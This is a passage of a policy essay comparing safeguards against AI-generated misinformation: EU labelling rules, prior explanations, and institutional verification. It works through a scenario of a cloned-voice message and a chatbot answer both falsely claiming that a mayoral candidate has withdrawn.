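| A chatbot's typed answer to one person | Hidden mark, and a notice that the user is talking to AI | Outside this Act | Visible label and hidden mark |

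The EU's rules for chatbots are narrower than its rules for published text. Under the European Commission's July guidelines (2026), for example, a news summary that only the person who asked for it can see needs no label as published text. The user still has to know that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. One prominent notice at the start will usually be enough, though the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings such as health or financial advice. Ana already knew she was using a chatbot, so a notice or reminder would not have made her doubt its answer about vinegar.

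There are gaps for recordings too. The European Commission explains that the Act does not apply to people who make deepfakes and share them on social media in a purely personal capacity. Forgers also have no reason to comply. As for the detection duty, the Commission's guidelines say a person's "first exposure" to the detection result comes when they decide to check the content, so people who never question a clip will not see the result.

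A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, can fill part of the gap. It requires very large platforms to reduce serious risks, and one option is to prominently mark deceptively realistic images, audio and video, whatever tool they were made with. This could include crude edits that no AI rule covers.

Independent experts wrote the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, to make labels more consistent. It describes an optional EU icon in three variants. A common icon should be easier to recognise, but readers will not be able to tell from a symbol for AI whether a human checked the text. In Altay and Gilardi's experiment, people who saw an unexplained label seemed to assume that nobody had.

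### Explanations before people see a claim

Educators, platforms or chatbots can also prepare people by explaining how AI produces content, reminding them that it makes mistakes, or asking them to think about accuracy. This approach assumes that people believe AI output partly out of habit and could learn to treat it more like hearsay.

*Confronting Misinformation Produced by Generative AI*, a review by the International Panel on the Information Environment, combined 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. It found that giving people corrective information beforehand was the most consistently effective measure, while the effects of labels varied much more.

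*A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, by two of the panel's scientists, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), reports that information given beforehand lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 SD. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who received it would rate a false claim less credible than 57% to 67% of people who did not receive it would. Even 0.17 SD is slightly larger than the usual penalty for an AI label.

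These figures measure only belief in misinformation, so they don't show what happens to belief in accurate information. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) found that people who read about generative AI judged more news to be false but became no better at telling true from false. Suppose one in twenty of the reports someone reads is false. An explanation that makes her a little more doubtful of everything will make her doubt nineteen true reports for every false one. That could still be worthwhile if the false report would have led her to refuse antibiotics, but the average effect on misinformation is not enough to show whether it is.

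People can also be influenced by a claim even when they find it less credible. Spearing, Gile and colleagues tested a passage about AI's unreliability, which lowered trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the misleading article's influence. The panel's category combines several kinds of prior information, and giving people a specific fact about a claim they are about to see may help more than a general lesson about AI and do less harm to their trust in other claims.

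The evidence has limits that matter for policy. Valenzuela and Herasimenka point out that most of it comes from the United States and Western Europe, and that people in controlled experiments may pay more attention than people scrolling through a feed. Most of the studies also used fixed passages of text. Conversations with chatbots appear to be more persuasive, so an explanation that protects readers of an article may lose its effect during a ten-minute chat.

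Specific information takes time to prepare, while false stories spread quickly. *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) describes research from Washington University in St. Louis and the California Institute of Technology suggesting that AI could counter false election stories as fast as they spread. Such a system would need the accuracy safeguards described above, or it could spread false corrections just as fast.

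### Institutions that check before they act

Some false claims do harm only when an institution acts on them. For example, a caller who sounds like a company's director can cause a loss only if the bank sends the money. The bank can prevent this by ending the call and ringing the director on the number in its records before it pays, because the forger does not control the director's telephone. Employees then do not have to recognise a cloned voice, which the detection experiments suggest they could not do reliably.

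A rule that employees must check every request for a large payment has them treat each request as hearsay until it is confirmed. They don't have to be sceptical by temperament or guess which requests need checking. Because checking is routine, it also catches fakes that nobody suspects.

Expertise is not a substitute for a rule requiring two independent confirmations. Valenzuela and Herasimenka describe how Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared a fake video of missiles falling on Tel Aviv in March 2026, even though he knew far more about the region than most viewers. A newsroom with that rule would probably have held the video back, even if its editors found it convincing.

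Courts can apply the same principle to recordings. The draft evidence rule on deepfakes is not in force, but judges can already hear evidence about where a recording came from and who has handled it.

Verification takes time and sometimes penalises honest people. A customer who has lost her phone may be unable to take the bank's call, and a source with a genuine recording may be too frightened to identify herself. Institutions can reserve the strictest checks for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse. But they can do nothing about a claim that people act on privately, as Ana did when she gargled with vinegar.

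### One false claim about a candidate

Suppose Ruth Keller is running for mayor, and on the Sunday before the vote Ana encounters a false claim that Keller has withdrawn. In one version, the claim arrives in the family chat as a twelve-second voice message in Keller's cloned voice. In the other, Ana asks a chatbot whether Keller is still running, and it replies that Keller withdrew on Friday and links to a local blog that printed the rumour.

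| Safeguard | Cloned voice | Chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on likeness | Can stop it, if the forger uses a service with consent checks | Do not apply |
| Accuracy of the answer | Helps only if Ana asks a chatbot about the message | Can stop it |
| Marks and labels | Can identify it as AI-made, if the mark survives and someone checks | Tell Ana what she already knows |
| Prior explanation | Can tell her where to confirm a withdrawal | Can tell her where to confirm a withdrawal |
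| Checks by institutions | Can keep it off the news and produce a public denial | Can give the chatbot an official list to consult |

A block on famous names would probably miss Keller, because a local candidate is unlikely to be on a list of public figures. A consent check protects her as well as it would protect a president, because it requires the speaker to take part. Neither safeguard will help if the forger uses a model at home.

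In the EU, whether the recording had to be labelled would depend on who made it. A consultant working for Keller's opponent would have to disclose that it was a deepfake, but a teenager who made and posted it for fun would fall outside the Act. A hidden mark might identify the recording in either case, but Ana would look for one only if she already suspected the message. The labelling rule for published text doesn't cover the chatbot's answer, because only Ana can see it. If a local news site published the same words without review, it would have to label them, and an editor who reviewed them properly should discover that they were false.

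The chatbot's developer can address the problem more directly by making the system check the election office's list of candidates before answering, or refer the user to the office when the list is out of date. Requiring it to cite a source would not be enough, because it could accurately cite the blog's claim that Keller withdrew. The system needs to treat a rumour on a blog as poor evidence when an official record exists.

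To help with both versions, the election office could announce in advance that it publishes every withdrawal on one page, and that voters should ignore news of any withdrawal not listed there. This should avoid much of the added suspicion of news in general that Tulin and colleagues found, because it gives people a reason to doubt only one kind of claim. It helps only if Ana has seen the announcement and remembers it.

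A radio station could call Keller's campaign on a known number before reporting the message. But the main danger is that Keller's supporters stay home on election day. This is harder to guard against than a fraudulent bank transfer because no institution can check a claim before a person decides not to vote.

The two versions also differ in how easily anyone can correct them. Keller's campaign may hear about copies of the voice message, and she can then deny it publicly, but nobody can recall the copies already in family chats. She may never learn what the chatbot told Ana. Once the developer knows, it can correct the answer for everyone who asks afterwards, and it could also notify Ana if it keeps a record of the conversation.
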